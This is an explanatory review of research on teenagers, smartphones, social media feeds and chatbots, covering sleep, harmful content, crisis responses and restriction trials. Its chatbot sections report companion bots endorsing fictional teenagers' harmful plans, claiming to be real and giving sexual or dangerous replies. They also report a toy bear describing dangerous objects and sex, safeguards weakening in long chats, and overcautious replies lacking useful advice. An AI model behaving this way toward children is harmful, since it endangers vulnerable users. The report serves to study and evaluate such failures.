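The best-known recent figure comes from *Smartphone Ownership, Age of Smartphone Acquisition, and Health Outcomes in Early Adolescence*, which analysed 10,588 ABCD participants. At age 12, the odds of insufficient sleep (under nine hours) were 1.62 times as high for the 6,739 who owned a smartphone as for the 3,849 who did not, with a margin of error from 1.46 to 1.79.

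The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported this as a 62% greater risk, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. If half of the children without phones slept too little, an odds ratio of 1.62 would mean that about 62% of phone owners did, whereas a 62% greater risk would mean that 81% did. The smaller difference is still large for a single possession. The odds of sleeping too little also rose by about 10% for each year earlier that a child got the phone.

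The researchers adjusted for income, puberty, other devices and how closely parents monitored their children. They also followed children who had no smartphone at 12. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that those who got one within the next year were more likely to sleep too little at 13 than those who still had none. A second study, by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern for children who got their first phone at 13, according to the hospital. Children who kept their phones outside the bedroom at night were less likely to sleep too little, which fits the New Zealand finding about screens in bed.

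Parents who decide that a child is old enough for a phone may also allow a later bedtime, so the phone may not be the only thing that changed. The measure of sleep is also crude. Another ABCD paper, *Prospective associations of sleep duration and screen time with transition from overweight/obesity*, uses one question asking caregivers how long the child sleeps on most nights. One boundary between the answer options is nine hours, so the ownership study probably used the same question. Some of those parents will have reported time in bed rather than time asleep.

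### Three weeks without a smartphone

Randomised trials avoid the problem of parents' choices. In the pilot trial reported in *Innovations in Practice*, researchers divided 82 British adolescents aged 13 to 18 into three groups for 21 days. One group of 26 gave up smartphones and social media, another 26 did the same but received a basic phone, and 30 carried on as usual. One or both of the groups that gave up smartphones and social media showed what the researchers called "tentative improvements" in sleep duration, daytime sleepiness, depressive symptoms, stress and working memory, compared with the group that carried on as usual. These improvements had disappeared two months later.

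With groups this small, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, which for sleep is roughly 40 minutes a night if these teenagers vary as much as the New Zealand ones. The study could have missed smaller benefits, and because it made two comparisons for each of several outcomes, some apparent benefits may have been due to chance. The participants also knew which group they were in. The gains faded after the teenagers began using their phones again, as would be expected if phones had been reducing their sleep, so the fading mainly suggests that three weeks away did not create lasting habits.

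An earlier study by the same team shows how expectations can inflate what children report. In *Swiped*, 26 pupils aged 12 gave up their smartphones for three weeks while a television crew made a documentary about them. They reported sleeping about an hour longer, but their watches recorded a gain of 20 minutes, which was not statistically significant (Henderson and Sullivan, 2025, *Understanding the effects of smartphones and social media use on adolescents*). Expectations may also have inflated the 14.5% fall in insomnia symptoms among young adults who reduced their social media use for a week (Lin, 2025, *Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes*). A larger trial in Bradford schools includes a night-time block on social media (ISRCTN, *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*).

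### Chatbots after bedtime

Researchers know far less about chatbot use and sleep. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, published in September 2026, cites no study that measured children's sleep with a device and compared it with their chatbot use. Its evidence on sleep comes from people's own accounts. In two qualitative studies, one based on teenagers' Reddit posts, adolescents and young adults described disrupted sleep among the signs of problematic use. The review also links dependence on AI with sleep problems in adolescents, but at least two of the three studies it cites for this surveyed college students.

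Usage logs by hour are just as scarce. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, students using a mental health chatbot averaged 17.5 interactions between 10 pm and 9 am and 4.6 during the rest of the day. The difference may overstate their preference for the night, because the window includes breakfast and the journey to class, and one of the daytime bands contained a single user. The students spent about nine minutes a week in the app, too little to reduce their sleep much. The pattern may be more typical of people seeking help with their mental health than of children who use ChatGPT for homework. The keystroke records that Maheux and colleagues analysed logged children's chatbot use directly, and time-stamped records of that kind could show how much of it happens after midnight.

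Chatting with a companion is interactive, and if doing it in bed had the same effect as the interactive use filmed in New Zealand, 20 minutes of it would shorten sleep by about 18 minutes. Companions that send messages first could wake a child as a friend's text does, and those that prolong the chat after a child says goodbye could delay putting the phone down. But a child who cannot sleep may also turn to a chatbot at 3 am, so night-time chats could be linked to short sleep even if they did no harm, or helped.

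A study could tell these possibilities apart by combining existing methods. *Links Between Objectively Measured Hourly Smartphone Use and Adolescent Wake Events* (2023) matched hourly records of screen time, pickups and notifications with data from wearable sleep trackers over 14 days. A similar study of chatbots would need to log each app separately and record whether the child or the app began the conversation. The tracker would show whether the child was already awake, and a short morning diary could record why they had opened the app.

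Researchers would not need a huge sample if they recruited children who already chat in bed. In New Zealand, a child's sleep varied by about an hour from night to night. With that much variation, detecting a 10-minute difference would take roughly 565 nights with a chat and 565 without. About 80 children could provide those nights in two weeks if they chatted on half of them. Ten minutes is worth detecting because the researchers behind the American phone logs cite evidence that 10 to 15 minutes more sleep is associated with better mental health and thinking.

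To test whether late-night chats cause children to sleep less, the researchers could block chatbots after bedtime on randomly chosen nights and leave other apps available. If the children slept longer on those nights, the chats had been shortening their sleep. If they slept no longer and spent the time on TikTok, the problem would be phone use in bed generally.

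## Tests with simulated child accounts: harmful content in feeds and chats

In a simulated-account test, researchers pose as a child, follow a script and score the results. The test measures the product, unlike surveys and sleep trackers, which collect data about children. It exposes no child to harmful content and doesn't rely on anyone remembering or admitting what they saw.

### What a pretend child can show

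For a feed, the script sets which videos the simulated child likes and how long it watches each one. For a chatbot, the script is a message or a whole conversation, and scorers usually check whether the replies recognise danger and direct the child to help. Because researchers control the simulated child's behaviour, they can change one detail at a time. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened pairs of TikTok accounts for 13-year-olds and gave one account in each pair a username that mentioned losing weight. Those accounts received 12 times as many recommendations of self-harm and suicide videos as the others. The exact ratio is unreliable because the test used only eight accounts, but a survey could not have isolated the effect of a username.

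The result also depends heavily on the script the account follows. Finding that a quarter of the posts shown to a simulated child are harmful would be alarming if half of all boys behave as the script did, but much less so if one in a hundred do. The test doesn't measure how many boys behave that way.

The results also depend on chance, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating and weight, cautions that its transcripts are snapshots and that paid versions might answer differently from the free ones it tested.

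Products also change between tests. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, put the same questions about a suicidal friend to chatbots in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024. All three chatbots in the first round gave a hotline number, but only Microsoft's gave 988, the current American one. By the second round the chatbots emphasised 988 and explained warning signs more fully. (Some of the extra length came from two questions that the researchers had added.)

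### Self-harm and body-image videos in feeds

In the most recent test of a feed, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, the same campaign group under a new name, opened six TikTok accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours. One account received harmful "looksmaxxing" content, which encourages young men to change their looks drastically, within eight minutes. Another received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. In the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules.

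Suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold between the first hour and the second. Faisal quotes the group as blaming the algorithm, but the group's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, says the rise came after the testers simulated worsening body anxiety, so some of the escalation was scripted. The testers also scrolled unusually fast. If each account ran for two hours, they saw a new post about every six seconds and must have skipped most videos almost at once. A boy who watches videos to the end would see far fewer posts in an evening, harmful or not.

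TikTok replied that six simulated accounts do not reflect how teenagers typically use the app. Six accounts are indeed too few for a precise estimate. Three of them ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole of suicide and self-harm content, but the true share of accounts following this script that would do so could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. However, the group wanted to know what happens to a boy who already dislikes his body, rather than to a typical teenager, so TikTok's point about typical use does not answer the group's question.

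Data from real users suggest that people with eating disorders get different feeds. For *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) collected a month of recommendations from 42 people with an eating disorder and 49 without. The first group received more than 40 times as many videos that encouraged eating disorders, although a ratio that large usually means the comparison group saw almost none.

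According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, one in nine YouTube recommendations to accounts simulating young girls contained harmful eating-disorder content. That share depends heavily on which videos the researchers played first. A survey gives a better idea of how many children see violent content. In 2024 the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, found that 70% of 13-to-17-year-olds in England and Wales had seen real violence on social media in the previous year, and that only 6% of those had searched for it.

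Platforms respond to such findings by pointing to their safety features. Duffy (2026), in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, notes that companies have for years presented these tools as proof that they put young users' wellbeing first. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports that researchers tested 86 of them on the four platforms in 2026 and found more than half broken, buried or missing. A determined parent can still find a buried setting, but a broken one may be worse than none, because the parent will stop checking.

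### Whether harmful videos change what teenagers do

Tests with simulated accounts cannot measure whether content harms children, and there is little evidence of harm from other research. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second.

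Most young people who see self-harm content come across it by accident, according to a University of Oxford study reported by Panousis (2026) in *Έρευνα-σοκ της Οξφόρδης*, an article for a Greek news site. This somewhat weakens the objection that people who already harm themselves look for such posts. But an encounter that feels accidental to a teenager may not be, since recommender systems respond to lingering on posts as well as to searching.

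Evidence on eating is more limited. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok may influence teen eating behaviors*, describes research suggesting that food videos may influence adolescents especially strongly, but this finding is tentative. It is reasonable to believe that repeatedly seeing self-harm content leaves some vulnerable teenagers worse off, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### Chatbots' answers to teenagers in crisis

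*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of assistants and companions. One researcher played teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or substance use to 25 popular chatbots. Two paediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each. The table shows how often each type of chatbot received the top score.

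| What the paediatricians scored | Assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Empathy | 93% | 42% |
| Easy to understand | 97% | 71% |
| Recognised the need for professional care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The empathy scores are surprising because companion apps sell warmth. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat three conversations with one chatbot as if they came from three chatbots, but differences this large would remain under a stricter analysis. It is less clear how good the higher-scoring chatbots were. Brewster told Science News (*As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*) that the team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, which made it difficult to generalize about their quality.

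Assistants may still account for more of the missed referrals. The typical assistant in the study had about 152 million visits a month and the typical companion 1.8 million. If teenagers in crisis made up the same share of visits to both, the assistant would fail to refer about 25 times as many of them, even though it refers a larger proportion. In practice, teenagers probably disclose crises in a larger share of visits to companions, which would narrow the gap.

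Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether ten chatbots would oppose harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. Each bot received six proposals. The two companion bots supported 7 of 12, and the eight bots that played therapists supported 12 of 48. All ten reacted to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three encouraged a depressed girl who referred to suicide only indirectly. Two companion bots are too few to represent the category, although their results are consistent with Brewster's.

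Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) covers Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. The charity tested them with psychiatrists from Stanford and judged them unsafe for anyone under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that testers easily got sexual role-play and dangerous advice from the companions, which also routinely claimed to be real despite their disclaimers. These testers were adults trying to get harmful replies, but children in the Australian survey reported similar replies in their own use.

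The makers of Nomi and Replika replied that their apps are for adults only, which is a weak defence where nobody checks users' ages. Nine of the 15 companions in Brewster and colleagues' study set a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 had any process for verifying age, and the study counted typing in a date of birth as verification. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, so the earlier test results no longer describe what a child who gives their true age will find there.

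Marketing is only a rough guide to risk, and Neugnot-Cerioli would judge a model by how it behaves instead of by product type. Products that promise therapy also vary in risk. Common Sense Media rated one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk in *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), which draws on more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps. The charity also identified what a safer design would look like.

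### Longer conversations

Many tests consist of one message and one reply, which can make chatbots look safer than they are. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in both short and long conversations. In short exchanges, all four generally responded to explicit statements about suicide by expressing concern and giving crisis resources. In longer ones, where testers posing as teenagers revealed symptoms gradually, the chatbots missed warning signs and drifted off topic. They sometimes responded to signs of an eating disorder with diet tips or a suggestion to see a stomach specialist. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered clues, but it too first treated them as signs of a physical illness.

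OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that the assessment did not reflect its safeguards, which included local crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. Anthropic and Google did not respond.

A language model normally takes in the conversation so far before each reply, so Common Sense Media's explanation for the decline, that chatbots treat each message somewhat separately, is not quite right. But the model may give little weight to a hint from forty messages ago, and a long friendly exchange may steer it towards replying in the same way. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and cites another study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on. It also points out that adolescents often disclose suicidal thoughts through hints spread over several messages.

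Feeds can also get worse with time, but for a different reason. TikTok's second hour was probably worse than its first partly because the recommender system had more data on what kept the account watching. With a chatbot, the danger depends mostly on what the child brings up, but the reply may fit the child's situation more closely than any video could.

The two kinds of test therefore measure different failures. The TikTok test measured how much harmful content the feed showed, and one post in four broke the rules. The latest test of ChatGPT, described below, measured how often the chatbot failed to offer help, and it missed more than one in four crisis referrals. A feed that showed a distressed child only football videos would pass the first kind of test because the videos are harmless, and feeds are not expected to notice distress.

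### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and filters for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13-to-17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's testing arm had finished a round of tests shortly before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards, more than 4,000 in all. These tests are the closest thing to a 2026 repeat of the earlier work, because no one appears to have rerun Brewster and colleagues' comparison on newer models.

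The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product "unacceptable", but its findings are mixed. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. It also generally withheld instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, according to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. But it missed more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought necessary, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Some protections got worse after the launch. The testers used the same prompts and kinds of account before and after, which strengthens the comparison, though OpenAI also updates its models for reasons unrelated to teen mode.

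If ChatGPT missed referrals at random, a teenager who showed signs of crisis on three separate days would have less than a 3% chance of getting no referral on any of them. The research on indirect language suggests that the misses are not random. A teenager who only hints at what is wrong could be missed on all three days, even if ChatGPT gives a hotline number every time someone says it plainly.

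The Institute and OpenAI disagree most sharply about alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the Institute inferred that alerts depend on accumulated history. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that much of the testing took place before linking had finished. Both explanations fit the results, because the older accounts had both a longer history and enough time to link. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would settle the question. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who have just switched on the alerts may not know that they aren't working yet.

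OpenAI also said its own data showed that under-18s received more hotline information during the period. That is compatible with ChatGPT missing a quarter of the crises, because a count of hotline messages leaves out the conversations that should have included one but didn't.

Another complaint shows a limit of testing with simulated accounts. Testers registered some accounts as adults, then told ChatGPT they were 13, and over many days it never moved them into teen mode. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals, not just a stated age, and that the switch may take up to two weeks. The signals include the times of day a person is active and what they usually talk about, which an adult with a script will struggle to fake. The failure is worrying, but ChatGPT might identify real 13-year-olds more reliably.

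*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, so in this case the organisation has criticised one of its funders. The Institute has also rated Grok and Google's AI search features "unacceptable" and Claude a "moderate" risk. Each label combines eight principles, from safety to the use of data, so the labels do not measure how often each product gives a child a dangerous answer.

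### Talking toys

AI toys let children who are too young to type talk to chatbots. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked with several of these toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find dangerous objects around the home and discussed sexual topics in detail. As with the assistants, its safeguards weakened in longer conversations. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale after a safety review of about a week.

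Common Sense Media has also warned parents against AI toy companions. Published tests cover only a handful of toys, so they cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that a company can put a model made for older users inside a toy for small children. The worst transcripts are a poor guide to ordinary use, because a four-year-old is unlikely to ask a toy about sex. However, a child that young is also much less able than a teenager to recognise a bad answer.

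### What counts as a good reply

Most of these tests treat a referral to a hotline as a success. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American text-message support service Crisis Text Line, consider that a bare minimum. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None had called the crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing. In another study they cite, only 4% of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, perhaps because developers had made the chatbots too cautious.

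A company could therefore improve its score by adding a phone number to every sad conversation, with little benefit to the children who read it. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that examined real conversations about suicide between young people and chatbots, or that followed the young people to see whether they sought help afterwards.

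## Experiments that reduce or block social media use

If social media harms mental health, people should feel better when they use it less. Experiments can test this directly, but most volunteers so far have been adults. Amy Orben, who co-leads a large new trial in England, knows of no high-quality study that substantially cut social media use among healthy under-18s and tracked the consequences, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Until her trial has results, the evidence on children comes mainly from experiments on screen use in general, small pilots, and changes in school rules and national law.

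### Two weeks without screens, one week without social media

Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, report results from SCREENS, a trial of 89 Danish families with 181 children, with an average age of about 9. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of the families to give up nearly all leisure screen use for two weeks. The children and at least one parent handed over their smartphones and tablets, and limited television and computers to three hours a week. The other families kept their usual screen habits. Tracking software and television monitors showed that 97% of the children in the first group kept close enough to the limit.

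Parents rated their children's difficulties on a 40-point questionnaire before and after the two weeks. Children who gave up screens improved by 1.67 points more than the others (d = 0.53, a large effect for this field), mostly because they had fewer emotional problems and less trouble with peers. However, the parents knew which group they were in, and those who had gone without phones had reason to notice any improvement. Their own wellbeing had also risen, so some children may have benefited from a more cheerful and attentive parent.

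Most of the children were also too young to be heavy users of social media, and the trial took away cartoons and games as well. It is good evidence that a short family break from screens helps young children, at least according to their parents, but much weaker evidence about how Instagram affects a 14-year-old.

In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues studied social media specifically, but in Americans aged 18 to 24. They monitored 373 people for two weeks and then offered them a week off social media, which 295 accepted. During that week, anxiety fell by d = 0.44 and depression by d = 0.37, but loneliness did not change significantly. Participants spent about 43 minutes more at home, so they do not seem to have used the time to go out.

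This study had no control group, which headlines about it tended to omit. Everyone who wanted the week off took it, and the researchers compared each person's scores before and after. People may be more willing to try a break when they feel bad, and bad spells often pass on their own. Anxiety can also fall because exams end, and some people give milder answers the second time they fill in a questionnaire. These effects would also have changed the scores of a randomly chosen control group, so the researchers could have subtracted that group's improvement. If it had improved by 0.3 standard deviations, for example, the break itself would account for only 0.14 standard deviations of the fall in anxiety. The 78 people who declined the break cannot serve as a control group, because they probably differed from the others in how much they wanted to stop.

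### Paying adults to leave Facebook and Instagram

In one of the largest experiments, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

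Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the other for one week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that the longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. With an effect of 0.06, a randomly chosen person from the six-week group would feel better than a randomly chosen person from the one-week group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the longer break made no difference.

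The effects may be larger than average in younger people. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram. The design could also understate the harm of social media as a whole, because people who left Instagram could spend that time on TikTok. But nobody in these trials was under 18, and an exploratory result in young women is a weak basis for estimating the effect on 13-year-old girls.

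### The dispute over pooled results

Christopher Ferguson, a sceptic about social media harm, pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024). The average effect (d = 0.09) was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and he concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm.

Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson should not have averaged studies in which participants gave up social media for a day with studies in which they gave it up for several weeks. If heavy users go through withdrawal in their first few days off, the short trials will cancel out a benefit in the long ones. Johannes Thrul and colleagues (2025) tested this by reanalysing the reduction trials in Ferguson's collection. Breaks of less than a week made people feel slightly worse (d = −0.17), and longer breaks made them feel slightly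 better (d = 0.17).

A withdrawal effect is plausible and would explain why the trials disagree. But Thrul and colleagues divided a small number of studies into groups when the results were already public, which makes it easier to find a chance pattern.

Later meta-analyses have not settled whether reducing social media use improves wellbeing. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants and found that restriction improved wellbeing by 0.17 standard deviations. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Perhaps cutting down helps more than quitting because people can still keep up with their friends.

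The 2020 election experiment had more than six times as many participants as Burnell's 32 trials combined, and it found a much smaller effect. That pattern often means that small trials with disappointing results went unpublished, but the election experiment also removed only one platform, which may explain some of the difference. For adults, the average benefit seems to be between 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations. This is small, as Ferguson argues, but Haidt is probably right that the effect is above zero.

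### Expectations, short trials and friends who stay online

Experiments that restrict social media can't use a placebo. Participants know what they have given up and can usually guess what the researchers expect, which can bias their answers. The pupils filmed for *Swiped* reported gaining far more sleep than their watches recorded. The bias can also run the other way, since a teenager who resents losing TikTok may exaggerate how miserable they feel. Trackers, school attendance and medical records are less vulnerable to both problems than questionnaires.

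Most trials last one to six weeks, which is long enough for mood to improve but not for a child to make new friends or take up a sport. Benefits may also fade, as they did after the 21-day British pilot. All of these trials take social media away from people who already have years of habits and friendships on it. The effect on a child who never starts could be quite different.

The hardest problem, which Haidt also sees in surveys of individuals, is that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online. Suppose that being off social media improves a girl's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, but missing her friends' conversations lowers it by 0.15. A trial that restricts only her would show a net benefit of 0.05. If all her friends stopped too, they would presumably find another way to talk, and she might gain the full 0.2. But if they did not find another way, restricting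 everyone could leave the whole group lonelier.

### The IRL trial and the British pilots

The IRL ("in real life") trial in Bradford addresses this problem by restricting social media use for whole school year groups. According to its public trial registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers plan to randomise 30 to 36 year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools. They aim to include 4,500 pupils, though the university's announcement gives about 4,000.

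All participating pupils install the same app. In half of the year groups, it only records use. In the other half, it limits social media to a total of one hour a day and blocks it from 9 pm to 7 am, for six weeks. The limit covers TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and four other platforms, but not WhatsApp, which many families rely on. It also doesn't cover chatbot apps, so pupils could spend the time they save talking to a chatbot. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report at the start and end. The researchers will also measure depression, sleep, bullying and time with friends and family.

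The trial had not begun recruiting when the researchers registered it in July 2026. Born In Bradford's *The IRL trial* lists autumn 2026 as the launch date in schools, and enrolment may continue until March 2027. The researchers hope to finish their analysis by the middle of summer 2027.

Randomising whole year groups gives less precise results than randomising individual pupils, because pupils in the same year at the same school tend to resemble each other. If that resemblance is slight (a correlation of 0.01), 4,500 pupils in 36 year groups provide about as much information as 2,000 pupils randomised individually. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for each pupil's anxiety at the start, but it would probably miss an effect as small as those in the deactivation experiments. The restriction may also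 not cover a whole peer group. The target averages about 125 pupils per year group, and many English schools have around 200 in a year, so a restricted pupil could still have many classmates online all evening.

In May 2026, Britain's government piloted restrictions on teenagers' social media use. For a month, one group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another stopped using social media between 9 pm and 7 am, a third deleted the apps, and a fourth changed nothing. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) draws on 309 interviews with 13-to-17-year-olds and their parents before the restrictions began, and a second round afterwards.

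Families found the night-time curfew the easiest to enforce and the best for sleep, although many teenagers used their apps earlier in the evening instead. The 15-minute limit often interrupted conversations and was followed least. Teenagers who deleted the apps described better concentration but also the greatest isolation. In all three groups, frustration in the first week commonly gave way to calm, which fits the idea that very short trials measure people when they feel worst.

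The pilots cannot show how well any restriction worked, because the organisers took families' preferences into account when forming the groups, and some teenagers who felt unable to follow their assigned rule followed a different one. DSIT also warned that the isolation partly came from being the only one in a friend group with a restriction. The pilots are more useful for designing a policy than for deciding whether to have one. The government announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June, before all the follow-up interviews were complete.

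### Facebook's arrival at American colleges, and phone bans in schools

Natural experiments can show what happens when a whole community changes at once. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The effects were consistent with students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

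This is some of the best evidence that social media can harm a whole community, because students did not choose when their college got access. The estimate was about the same as the 0.09 that Allcott's team found when people left Facebook one at a time. It should have been far higher if the collective harm were many times the individual harm. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Facebook of 2005 ran on computers, had no like button, and for most of the period had no central feed. Today's platforms could be more harmful to a 13-year-old than that website was to a 20-year-old.

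School phone bans also restrict a whole peer group, but only during school hours. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and some with permissive ones. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but not significantly less over the whole day, and their mental wellbeing was no better.

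Sara Abrahamsson's *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in Norway, where schools introduced bans in different years. After a ban, bullying declined, and girls' specialist consultations for psychological symptoms fell by more than half. The consultation figures come from medical records, which don't depend on what pupils expect a ban to do. Unlike the English researchers, Abrahamsson could also follow schools before and after a ban. But a fall of more than half is surprisingly large for a rule that applies for a few hours a day, and schools that banned phones may also have been tackling bullying in other ways. Together, the two studies make it plausible that bans reduce bullying at school, but less likely that they change much at home.

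### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms as covered by the law, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows without an account.

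Two studies surveyed children just before the law and about three months after it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 for a study in the *BMJ*. (*Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, discusses the first of these. Stanford is the regulator's academic partner, so its article is not a third study.)

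| | eSafety Commissioner | Barnes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Survey panels, with quotas to resemble the population | Advertisements and mailing lists, two thirds from New South Wales |
| Main comparison | The same children before and after | Adolescents just under and just over 16 |
| Under-16s using a restricted platform, before | 85.9% in the past four weeks | 95–98% in the past week |
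| Under-16s using a restricted platform, after | 81.5% | 86–89% |
| Under-16s with their own account | 52.4% before, 42.1% after | 54–68% of those still using a platform |

Both studies found that most children kept using restricted platforms. In the regulator's survey, only 3% of children had held an account before the law and had stopped using restricted platforms altogether by March. The *BMJ* figures probably overstate the decline, because Barnes and colleagues appear to have calculated the later percentages from everyone they recruited, including 26 under-16s who dropped out. Among those who stayed, about 95% still used a restricted platform, compared with 96% of the full group at the start.

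Children seldom needed elaborate tricks to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account told the regulator that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. These answers support the regulator's view that the platforms are mainly at fault, though the regulator enforces the law and so has an interest in blaming the companies instead of the law.

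Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are much alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a jump in daily use at 16 would probably be due to the law. Barnes and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the share using social media daily by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 92 points to an increase of 83. Only 87 adolescents were close enough to 16 to be included. The researchers acknowledged that the study was too small, so newspapers overstated the result when they treated it as proof that the law had failed.

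An effect is also hard to detect around age 16, because software that estimates age from a selfie can easily mistake a 15-year-old for a 16-year-old, so the law may be least effective just below the cut-off. A cruder comparison in the same data hints that the law had some effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14-to-15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. However, the older group had only 100 members, and turning 16 brings other changes in Australia, such as a learner's driving licence.

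### What weak compliance does to the estimate of benefit

The regulator's survey found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing after three months. It would probably have found no change even if social media is harmful, because so few children had lost access. The average effect of a law is roughly the share of children whose behaviour it changes multiplied by the effect on each of them. The share with an account fell by about 10 percentage points, so if losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.02, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

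The survey could reliably have detected an average change of about 0.1 standard deviations, assuming a child's two answers correlate at about 0.6. To produce a change that large, losing an account would have had to improve each affected child's wellbeing by a full standard deviation, well beyond what therapy usually achieves for depressed teenagers. The result therefore rules out only an implausibly large benefit. It also depends on a simple before-and-after comparison, with the first survey at the end of the Australian school year and the second in term time, so the return to school could have masked a benefit.

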